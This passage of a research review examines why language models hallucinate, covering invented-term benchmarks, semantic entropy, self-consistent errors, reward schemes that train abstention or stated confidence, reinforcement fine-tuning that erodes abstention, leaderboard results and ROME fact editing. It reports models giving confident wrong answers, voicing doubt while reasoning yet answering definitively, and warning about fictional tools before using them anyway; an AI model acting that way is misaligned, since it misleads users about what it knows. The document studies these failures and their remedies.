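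Some of the invented terms also combine real ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis", which joins a real drug and a real condition. A model that explains it as a skin reaction to the drug has said nothing obviously false, but the benchmark would count this as a hallucination. The invented names of events and works have a related weakness, since human judges rated them less specific than real but rare names.

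Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. Llama 3 70B invented meanings for terms about twice as often as Llama 3 8B. More capacity to store facts does not help when there is no fact to store, and a larger model may have more material from which to make up an answer. Specialist training had mixed effects. Medical training lowered Gemma 3 4B's hallucination rate on medical terms from 90% to 47%, but legal training raised Mistral 7B's rate on legal terms from 64% to 90%.

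An abstention can also contain a hallucination. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that declined the question and found that 11 made a false claim about something related. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that included nonexistent tools and methods, and found the reverse case, in which a model warns that something is wrong and then carries out the request anyway. Such warnings accompanied 29% of the hallucinations from the three models that hallucinated least, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. Sometimes only the name was fictional, and the model had attached it to ordinary working code.

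### Obscure things and invented ones

People often ask about obscure things but rarely about things a researcher has made up. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Its questions about art and research used the same templates for fabricated items as for real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The full set of 350 questions also covered obscure or fabricated facts in history, geography and science.

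In both art and research, the models abstained more often on the fabricated items and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure title leaves a slight trace in a model's training, while a fabricated one leaves no consistent trace. The slight trace puts the model in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", where it does not know the answer but has some chance of guessing it.

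That explanation follows the objective account, because a guess about a real painting can earn a point. On the recognition account, the internal check wrongly classifies the trace as knowledge, as it may have done with Karpathy's name. A researcher could test between the two accounts by telling the model that errors carry a heavy penalty and seeing whether it stops guessing about obscure items. If it stops, the model could detect its own uncertainty. If it keeps guessing about them but still declines the fabricated items, the check is probably at fault.

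Jung and Gonen seem to disagree with Fan and colleagues, arguing that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. The rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common ones. Combinations with many abstentions on invented concepts therefore tend to have many on rare ones too, but the rates for rare concepts could still be lower throughout, as Fan and colleagues found. A benchmark of invented names can help rank models by caution, but it may understate how often they guess about obscure things that exist.

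The effect of thinking before answering depended on the model. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking than without, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the reasoning models made up answers more often than most of the others, but GPT-OSS 20B did so less often at medium effort than at low. At medium effort, however, it sometimes reached its output limit before answering, and the rates exclude those cases.

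### From repeating to inventing

All of these models had been fine-tuned. Models that have only been pretrained have never learned to abstain as an assistant would, so they show what next-word prediction alone produces when a model lacks the answer. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied this in *From Loops to Oops* by prompting models for lists with more items than there were correct answers. One prompt read "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and left the model to write the list. The rings have five colours, so the model soon runs out of right answers.

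They describe three "fallback behaviours" that a model may then show: repeating items already on the list, falling into a pattern that varies slightly from line to line, or hallucinating new items. Their clearest comparison uses Pythia, a family of eight pretrained models that differ in size but learned from the same data in the same way. The smallest models mostly repeated themselves. The larger ones gave more correct answers and repeated themselves less, but also hallucinated more.

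The pattern held when questions had no right answers. A model asked to list 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist who does not exist, could only repeat itself, invent titles or stop. On questions like this, about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters were invented, compared with over 30% from larger ones. None of the Pythia models abstained.

The same shift occurred as a single model trained for longer. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated itself. With more training, it repeated itself less and gave more right answers and more invented ones. Fine-tuning to follow instructions pushed most models further in that direction. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because its fine-tuned version often ended the list early or changed the subject.

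A model can invent a convincing manga title only after it has learned what manga titles look like. As the model improved, invented titles replaced a cruder failure that any reader would notice. If hallucination came mainly from a breakdown, we would expect it to fade with improvement instead. The shift to invented titles also happened during pretraining, so benchmark scoring did not cause it.

The prompts strongly encourage invention. In real text, a list introduced as having 25 items nearly always contains 25, so a good predictor will keep adding items until it reaches that number. Ivgi and colleagues therefore also removed the number and showed the models examples of abstaining, but the models still hallucinated. They also found that drawing tokens at random, instead of always taking the most probable one, reduced repetition but increased hallucination. Using random sampling to prevent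 repetition may therefore lead to errors that are harder to spot.

### Asking the same question many times

Repeating a question can help separate guesses, which should vary, from stored falsehoods, which should stay the same. Simply counting different answers does not work well, because "3 July", "July 3rd" and "the third of July" are all the same answer.

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar dealt with this in 2023 by grouping answers according to meaning. Farquhar and colleagues then brought their measure, semantic entropy, to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is:

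H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. Suppose a model gives a chemist's birthday ten times. Six answers mean 3 July, three mean 15 June and one means 1 January. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and H is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.3 bits. H would be zero if all ten answers meant 3 July, and about 3.3 bits if all ten were different dates. A detector flags the answer as a likely hallucination when H exceeds a threshold.

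A wrong birthday that the model has stored also scores zero, so the measure can detect guesses but not the errors that the storage account attributes to interference.

### Errors that come back unchanged

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how the balance between these two kinds of error changes with model size. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Whenever a model's most probable answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first, and as inconsistent otherwise.

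Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed at about the same level or rose slightly, so they make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. These errors show no sign of uncertainty when someone repeats the question, which is a problem for a version of the objective account that treats every hallucination as a guess the model could have withheld.

The count depends on how the researchers sampled, though. They used a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens more strongly than the model's own probabilities do. If a one-token answer has a probability of 80% and its only rival has 20%, this temperature raises the first probability to about 94%, and 15 draws will all give that answer about 40% of the time. With the original probabilities, they would do so only about 4% of the time. Some of the self-consistent errors may therefore be strong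 leanings rather than fixed beliefs, although that cannot explain why the two kinds of error change so differently with model size.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Popular falsehoods from the web should mislead both models, so most of these errors probably have causes particular to one model. However, the Llama model is five times as large, so the overlap may be low partly because it knew more of the answers.

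The table shows how well four methods separated wrong answers from right ones. Each entry is the range of AUROCs (0.5 is chance) across four models and both sets of questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
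| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy collapses in the last column almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. The probe's result is more informative because it shows that even when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its internal state usually differs somewhat from its state when it is right. Detection improved further when they added a second probe that read another model's internal state as that model processed the answer, which fits the finding that models seldom share these errors.

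### Whether a model can report its own ignorance

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models judge their own answers (the second method in the table above). They gave the model a question with the answer it had proposed, and used the probability it assigned to the word "True" as its confidence. However, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's calibration.

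Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, tested whether a model can recognise false sentences it wrote itself. They took 26,803 sentences stating known facts, such as that the musician Paul Mounsey is Scottish. The model paraphrased each one, then wrote a false version by changing one key word, for example to say that Mounsey came from Ireland. It then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation.

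| Model | False sentences detected, direct answer | False sentences detected, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4% | 68.5% |

When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered directly, it flagged only about 13% of the sentences, although half were false. Reasoning helped because the model first wrote down information about Mounsey and then compared the sentence with it. This kind of check depends on having the relevant fact, so it works worst where a model is most likely to lack it. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected over 80% of false sentences in areas such as geography and companies, but fewer than 40% in those about people and entertainment. Detection also correlated with the subject's popularity, at 0.57.

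These models are old, and the test may overstate how well they recognise their own errors. Kadotani and colleagues hid the altered word and asked the model to fill the gap, and it chose the same false word only 3.17% of the time. That is more than the 0.775% they expect by chance, but the model would still seldom have made these errors on its own. Its real hallucinations may be harder for it to recognise, because the stored associations that produced them would also make them look right.

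Newer models clearly have some signal of what they don't know. GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on SimpleQA questions it could not answer, and GPT-OSS 20B rejected most invented terms when asked directly whether they exist. But these models lack a signal that is reliable for obscure facts and that affects the answer without the model being asked to check. As an earlier section described, researchers who examined models' internal features found a similar gap between detecting an unfamiliar name and declining to answer.

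### Certain and wrong, with the right answer available

Most of the wrong answers so far occurred because the model did not know the right one. To rule out that cause, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, kept only questions that a model had answered correctly every time over several attempts. They then placed each question in a longer prompt that should not change the answer. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test.

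For each answer that became wrong, Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by the same two properties, knowledge and certainty.

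Fine-tuning increased certainty in wrong answers. About 20% of the pretrained Mistral 7B's wrong answers to the child had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the fine-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

Simhi and colleagues measured how much the confident errors in the two settings overlapped by dividing the number that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, with certainty measured by probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for random selections of the same number of wrong answers. A model thus seems prone to confident errors on some questions regardless of how they are framed.

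The framing with Alice and Bob is a poor test of honesty, however. In that prompt, Alice is the smarter student, a guess is better than no answer, and Bob answers the questions. A program that predicts text might reasonably write wrong answers for Bob. The child's prompt has no such setup and still produced confident errors, so role-playing can't be the whole explanation.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found comparable failures in newer commercial models. They wrote 2,925 short biographies, each of which fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out. They asked each model to choose between the two names, and separately asked it two questions about the final fact, one for each scientist.

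With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. It had answered both separate questions correctly in 61% of those cases. GPT-5.2 with extensive thinking was wrong 10.3% of the time, and it had answered both questions correctly in 53% of those cases. No model had answered both questions incorrectly in more than 5.5% of its errors. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and thinking level made no errors.

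Hu and colleagues explain this as competition between associations. A biography that mentions relativity strongly suggests Einstein, so a model may answer "Einstein" even if the text adds that the person did not formulate the theory. In their mathematical model, this kind of shortcut beats the right answer if it was sufficiently more frequent in training. This result depends partly on the assumption that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which is a strong assumption when the prompt contains the decisive fact. They also could not measure the frequencies, because the companies do not publish their training text.

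GPT-5.2 with extensive thinking made errors on 8.2% of the questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, compared with 13.5% of the others. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model chose the more famous name when it didn't know the answer. Hu and colleagues conclude that specific links, such as one between a person and a prize, pull the model toward wrong answers, and that fame in general does not. They didn't test such links separately, so this remains a conjecture.

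The experiment also did not invite the models to abstain, and Hu and colleagues did not study fabrication from missing knowledge. The results still bear on remedies. A model that held more facts would still make many of these errors, because it already had the facts it needed. Abstaining whenever repeated answers disagree would not help much either. Semantic entropy, which measures that disagreement, separated Llama 3.1 8B's right choices from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53.

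## What happens when training rewards admitting ignorance

If models guess because training and scoring reward guessing, then changing the reward should make them guess less, even if they know no more than before. Telling a model the penalty for an error, as Kalai and colleagues did, changes its incentives for a single question. Developers can also build the penalty into training, which changes the parameters that determine whether the model answers.

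### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced binary grading with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. As with the one-point penalty discussed earlier, a model does best to answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

Nobody has to tell the model how sure it is. As in training with binary grading, the method compares a group of attempts at the same question:

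advantage = (reward for the attempt − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. In the earlier example of four abstentions, three wrong guesses and one right guess, binary grading discouraged the abstentions. With three reward values (1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer), the average is (1 − 3)/8, or −0.25, so abstaining scores above average and training favours it. If three of the guesses had been right and one wrong, the average would be 0.25 and training would discourage abstaining. Training favours abstaining whenever wrong guesses outnumber right ones, so the 50% threshold comes from the model's own success rate on each question.

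Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on a set of factual questions called CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. They also trained some versions to imitate the right answers, and others to imitate "I don't know" on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The table gives average percentages across the four sets when the models had no documents to consult.

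| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama, imitating right answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, imitating answers and abstentions | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Llama, reward for right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, no further training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
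| Qwen, imitating right answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, imitating answers and abstentions | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Qwen, reward for right answers only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, three-valued reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Comparing the two rewards comes closest to holding knowledge fixed, because the starting model and training questions are the same and the rewards differ only in how they treat abstentions. With the three-valued reward, Llama gave 43 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than with the other reward. It also gave 6 fewer right ones, some of which were presumably lucky guesses. The objective account predicts this pattern, and the effect is large.

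How often the model abstains also depends on the reward for abstaining. In a version of the test where Llama could read retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues changed that reward from 0 to −0.5 or 0.5. A right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so if p is the chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1. The model should therefore answer when p is above 25% if the reward for abstaining is −0.5, and above 75% if it is 0.5.

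| Reward for abstaining | Model should answer above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for admitting ignorance from 0 to 0.5 lowered the share of right answers by 6.1 points and the share of wrong ones by only 3.6 points. This is roughly what the scoring rule implies, since at the higher reward the model scores better by withholding answers that have a 50% to 75% chance of being right. A developer who wants very few errors must accept that the assistant will withhold many right answers, even if it estimates its chances well.

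A faulty grader can lead a model to decline nearly every question. In most of the experiments, a language model graded the answers. When a simpler rule-based program did the grading, Llama answered 3.6% of questions wrong and, by subtraction, almost none right. Such a program probably rejects many right answers because of their wording, which makes abstaining safer. Llama presumably still had most of its knowledge, even though the reward had trained it to abstain.

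### Whether the abstentions follow knowledge

After training with the three-valued reward, both models declined mainly the questions they would have got wrong. The share of attempted questions they answered correctly rose from 38% to 60% for Llama and from 27% to 59% for Qwen. Declining questions at random would have left those shares unchanged.

Abstentions learned by imitation were much less accurate. The Llama model that imitated "I don't know" abstained almost as often as the one trained with the three-valued reward, but only 37% of its attempted answers were right. Imitation also lowered accuracy in the version that never abstained, so poor abstentions explain only part of the difference. The difference was larger on school mathematics, which none of the training questions covered. The original Llama solved 83% of the problems. The version that imitated abstentions declined 91.3% of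 them and solved 2.4%, while the version trained with the three-valued reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

These results fit Schulman's warning that example answers can teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when. He recommended reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and Wei and colleagues found that it matters whether those answers are current. With retrieved documents, training Llama on a fixed collection of preferred and rejected responses lowered its average error rate only from 54.1% to 51.1%. Applying the three-valued reward to new answers throughout training lowered it to 18.8%. Extra credit for abstaining on questions the model had failed 256 times brought no further improvement. The researchers suggest that labels based on those failures go out of date as the model changes.

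The trained models still answered some kinds of question too often. MuSiQue, one of the four test sets, requires a model to combine several facts. The three-valued reward cut Llama's errors on MuSiQue from 64.7% to 16.0%, but only about a third of the answers it attempted were right, so it would have scored higher by declining every question. On CRAG, the set it had trained on, 70% of its attempted answers were right.

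### A reward for stating confidence

A model that is unsure can abstain, or it can answer and say how confident it is. A user who reads "15 June, 5% confident" knows not to rely on the date. Such a guess is not a hallucination in the sense used here, provided the stated confidence is honest.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Write c for correctness, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is:

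reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01, or 0.99, while a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.81. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

p × [1 − (q − 1)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, any difference between q and p lowers the expected reward, so the best stated confidence is p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose its most likely answer. If one candidate has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, stating those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming certainty in the first lowers its expected reward to 0.20.

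The reward needs both terms. With the Brier term alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is −p(1 − p), or −0.24 when p is 60%. A model could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding the correctness term removes that incentive for the Brier score, but not for every way of scoring confidence. With the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected total of about −0.07, still less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

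Damani and colleagues took the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B and trained it separately on mathematics questions and on HotpotQA questions, which required combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of those paragraphs. They tested each trained model on its own kind of question and on several others, including trivia, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence.

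| Training | Right, trained kind | Calibration error, trained kind | Right, other kinds | Calibration error, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
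| Mathematics: answers and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy on the kinds of question used in training and greatly improved calibration. On other kinds, it roughly halved the calibration error, but the remaining error of more than 20 percentage points is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

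The HotpotQA model trained only for right answers seems to have given almost every answer a confidence near 100%. It was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.37, and 53.9% of the time on other kinds of questions, with an error of 0.46. In both cases, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 1, as they would if every answer had 100% confidence. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it gave no information about which answers were right. The confidence reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other questions, which is useful but far from reliable.

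Prompting a model to analyse its uncertainty improved calibration much less than the confidence reward did. When Damani and colleagues gave this instruction to the model trained only for right answers, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis. A second model, trained to predict whether the first was right, also had a low error on HotpotQA, at 0.07, so a developer could add a separate judge instead of changing the main model.

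This experiment tests stored knowledge less directly than Wei and colleagues' results without documents. Its HotpotQA questions come with paragraphs, so a model may be unsure because the text is incomplete rather than because it lacks a fact. Its other questions include trivia and SimpleQA, which do test stored facts, but the averages combine them with mathematics and reasoning questions.

### Training that removes abstention

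If a model can learn to abstain through rewards, it should stop abstaining when doing so earns no reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four Qwen and Llama models on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but the models almost stopped giving that reply. On one set of unanswerable mathematics problems, the assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B abstained 30% of the time before this training and 8% afterwards.

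In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The problem has no unique answer unless it states the first number, and the researchers had removed that information. The model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for abstaining on them. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after training with and without these problems.

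| Model | Mathematics, without | Mathematics, with | Factual, without | Factual, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, have no known answer. Because the models had trained only on mathematics, Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But none of the tests included factual questions with known answers, so a model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything other than mathematics would also score 99%.

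On mathematics, where the researchers did measure the effect on accuracy, most changes were between 0 and 5 percentage points, with losses of up to 10 points on one small set of competition problems. Accuracy fell more when a larger share of the training problems were unanswerable. When half were, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%, perhaps partly because it had fewer solvable problems to learn from. Some problems were also mislabeled. A manual check of 300 samples from each of two problem-writing models found that about 87% of the altered problems from the chosen one were correct, so training probably taught models to abstain on some problems that had a solution.

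In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same loss in models trained by other developers. They collected more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One is about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. Others have false premises or concern events after the model's training. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science.

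Those two models learned largely by imitating written reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of fine-tuning. Imitation, followed by training on preferred and rejected responses, increased abstention on most kinds of question. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program verified as correct, reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues identified abstentions with a small language model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a large drop, but it could miss a small one.

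The reasoning models tested often expressed doubt while thinking and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have some internal understanding of whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain. This pattern is easier to explain as a trained habit of finishing with an answer than as an inability to recognize unanswerable questions. A prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in reasoning models and others, which also suggests that training had not removed the ability to recognize such questions.

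Most of these questions are defective or have no answer, so they don't test for gaps in a model's knowledge. Wei and colleagues' results do address such gaps, because their questions had answers. Rewarding only correct answers lowered abstention from about 15% to between 0 and 1%.

### Where the leading models stand

*AA-Omniscience* allows a comparison of commercial models on this point, because its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Models answer its 6,000 questions, on 42 subjects, without tools. They are told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. At its launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

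Artificial Analysis, which publishes the benchmark, keeps its standings up to date. The table shows right and wrong answers separately for seven models. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and rounded, and the last column is the remainder.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
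| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Newer models make fewer errors, but much of the improvement comes from knowing more. When Claude Opus 4.1 did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of abstaining, while Fable 5.1 did so over two thirds of the time. Fable 5.1 makes fewer errors in total only because it answers far more questions correctly. The questions it still misses are presumably harder, which may make its ignorance harder to detect, but there is no sign in the figures that it has become more willing to abstain.

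The two Gemini models show the opposite change. In earlier standings from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro, but its errors fell from 40% to 22%, a drop that more knowledge cannot explain. Google may have changed the reward for abstaining or improved the model's estimate of its own chances of being right, but the scores do not show which. The change was not universal. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy when Artificial Analysis listed it, but it still gave a wrong answer to most of the questions it could not answer. Claude Opus 5, in a later list from Artificial Analysis, fell between the two.

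By early October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Fable 5.1 had the two highest accuracy figures at the time, 68% and 67%, and the third highest was 66%. Carbon therefore got at most 66% of the questions right and at most about 12% wrong, so it declined or partly answered most of the questions it did not get right. By the same reasoning, Opus 5.5 got at most about 18% wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 in a slightly older list from Artificial Analysis, which implies that it got at most 21% wrong.

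That older list also shows why a low hallucination rate is not enough to judge a model by. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that can hold little knowledge of 42 professional subjects. It must be declining nearly every question it cannot answer, and perhaps many that it could.

Companies sometimes release models that abstain less than their predecessors. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6, but its Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without tools. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and that its net score is slightly lower. One would expect these results if Mythos 5.1 required less confidence before answering.

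All these rates come from questions chosen to be difficult, so they overstate how often the models are wrong in ordinary use. Inviting the models to abstain has the opposite effect, because few users do so in their prompts.

### What a successful remedy says about the cause

The training experiments are causal evidence that the reward substantially affects whether a model admits ignorance, at least for open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the starting model and questions the same, and errors fell by more than two thirds. Shi and colleagues removed abstention with one reward and restored it with another.

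Changing the reward can reduce hallucination even if the old reward did not cause it. Ivgi and colleagues found that pretrained models invent book titles before anyone rewards them for answering. Every number above is also consistent with the storage account. If interference had blurred a fact, the model would often get it wrong on repeated attempts, and the three-valued reward would teach it to decline the question. The reward would not restore the fact, and Llama's correct answers without documents did fall slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%.

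The results count more heavily against a strong form of the recognition account, on which models abstain badly because they cannot distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Llama could remove most of its errors and keep nearly all of its right answers, so it must have had a usable signal that its earlier training had not taught it to use. The signal was imperfect. With a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, Llama should have answered only when it had a better than 75% chance of being right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered should have been well above 75%, but it was 76%.

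The method also cannot directly correct some errors. Tan and colleagues found questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If all eight attempts at such a question are wrong, each earns −1, so the average is −1 and every advantage is zero. Training on that question then changes nothing, because the model never produces the abstention that would earn a higher reward. It can learn to decline such questions only by generalising from others where it is less consistent, and the researchers did not measure whether it does.

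## What happens when stored knowledge is edited or supplemented

The experiments with rewards changed the reward for answering but left the model's stored facts mostly unchanged. Other researchers have changed the facts and kept the reward the same. If faulty storage causes hallucination, a model should stop stating a falsehood once someone corrects the stored fact or puts the right one in the prompt. It is less obvious how the model will respond to the next question it cannot answer.

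### Finding where a model recalls a fact

To edit a fact, researchers have to choose which part of the network to change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a procedure called causal tracing to make this choice. The procedure runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

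In the first run, they record the vector at every token and layer. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model loses information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the recorded vectors. The effect of that vector is:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

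A large effect means that the vector carries much of the information the model needs to name the city.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

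### Writing a new answer into one layer

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats a weight matrix W in one feed-forward layer as a memory. Multiplying W by a subject's key gives the value stored for that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds the Space Needle's key k\* and a new value v\*, then changes W so that multiplying it by k\* gives v\*.

To get the key, the researchers feed the model the subject's name after 50 short random passages and average the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. For the value, they search for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", which helps to preserve what the model has learned about the kind of thing it is. They then change W:

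new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which directions are common among keys. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*. For another subject with key k, the output also changes, by this fraction of the full change:

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

If C had no influence, and the two keys each had a length of 1 and an overlap of 0.7, the other subject would receive 70% of the change meant for the Space Needle. Kaplan and colleagues studied this kind of interference in fine-tuning. Including C reduces the interference because the edit then relies less on directions that many subjects share.

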